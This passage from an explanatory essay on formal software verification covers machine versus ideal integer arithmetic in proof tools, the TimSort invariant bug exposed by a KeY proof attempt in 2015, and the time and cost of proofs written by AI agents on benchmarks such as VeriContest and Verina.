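A simple reference program can replace the written specification. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents rewrote programs and proved that each new version gave the same output as the old one on every input. They produced verified improvements for 156 of Verina's 189 programs. Differential testing makes the same comparison, but only on a sample of inputs. Both methods depend on the reference program being correct.

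### Ideal integers and machine integers

A proof holds only for the arithmetic it assumes. Dafny's ordinary integers have no upper limit, so Dafny would accept the midpoint calculation that overflowed in Java's binary search. Verus uses Rust's fixed-size integers and requires a proof that every sum fits. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that this requirement is one reason for Verus's lower scores. In the Lean translation that Serbanuta and colleagues used, an overflow makes the program return an error, so the proof has to rule out overflow.

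### The TimSort bug

In 2015, an attempted proof exposed a bug in TimSort, the default sorting method in Python, Java and Android. De Gouw and de Boer had already verified two simpler sorting programs with KeY, a proof checker for Java that takes overflow into account. Their attempt to prove TimSort correct failed because the program itself was broken.

TimSort finds stretches of the list that are already in order, called runs, and merges them. It keeps the lengths of the runs waiting to be merged in a small array. The intended invariant is that each run is longer than the next two combined. If it holds, the lengths grow so quickly from the end of the array to the start that even a huge list needs only a few dozen entries. Java's implementation uses a fixed array size based on this limit.

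To maintain the invariant, the program checked only the last three runs. Suppose the lengths are 120, 80, 25 and 20, and a run of 30 arrives. Because 25 is less than 20 + 30, the program merges the 25 and the 20, which leaves 120, 80, 45 and 30. The last three runs now satisfy the invariant, since 80 is more than 45 + 30, so the program stops merging. But 120 is less than 80 + 45, so the invariant fails for the first three runs. On a list with enough such violations, the array runs out of room and the program crashes.

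Testing was unlikely to find this bug. Codeforces user dj3500 noted that the smallest list that triggers the crash has 67,108,864 elements. According to ERCIM News' *Java bug fixed with formal methods*, the bug had been known since 2013, but nobody had fixed it correctly.

The fault is best classified as a plan error, because programmers had faithfully copied a merging rule that doesn't maintain its invariant. The Python version had the same fault, and acehreli (2015), in *TimSort algorithm is incorrect*, reported it in D's standard library. The proof attempt exposed the fault because it required the rule to preserve the invariant on every pass.

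The researchers repaired the rule by checking one run further back, and proved that the new version can't crash in this way. Python's developers adopted the repair, but Java's enlarged the array instead. *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort* (2018) described an input that needed 50 entries in Java's array, which had room for 49, so the program could still crash.

In *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, Schmitt and Ulbrich verified Java's other main sorting program and found that the code was right but a loop invariant in its comments was false.

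### What a proof costs

Someone has to write the specification, or at least read it closely enough to trust it. In VeriContest, the median specification has 26 lines, the median program 33 and the median proof 94. A person who relies on the proof doesn't have to read it, but the specification is nearly as long as the code. Expert review took about seven minutes per problem.

Proofs have become cheap for short programs. Opus 5.5 took a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 per theorem, and running the whole benchmark cost $1,792. Ganguly and colleagues' agent took a median of 19 minutes per solved Verina task and cost an average of about 6 cents per task at list prices, including failed attempts. By comparison, a few hundred tests of a program this short usually finish in seconds. Proofs also need upkeep, because changing one function can invalidate proofs throughout a repository.

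When people wrote all the proofs, verification was so expensive that it was largely limited to software where a fault would do great damage, such as operating system kernels, cryptographic code and distributed systems. Agents are now extending it to other software, including a version of DEFLATE, the compression method used in zip files, and a compiler for Ethereum smart contracts. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents working in parallel moved a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks.
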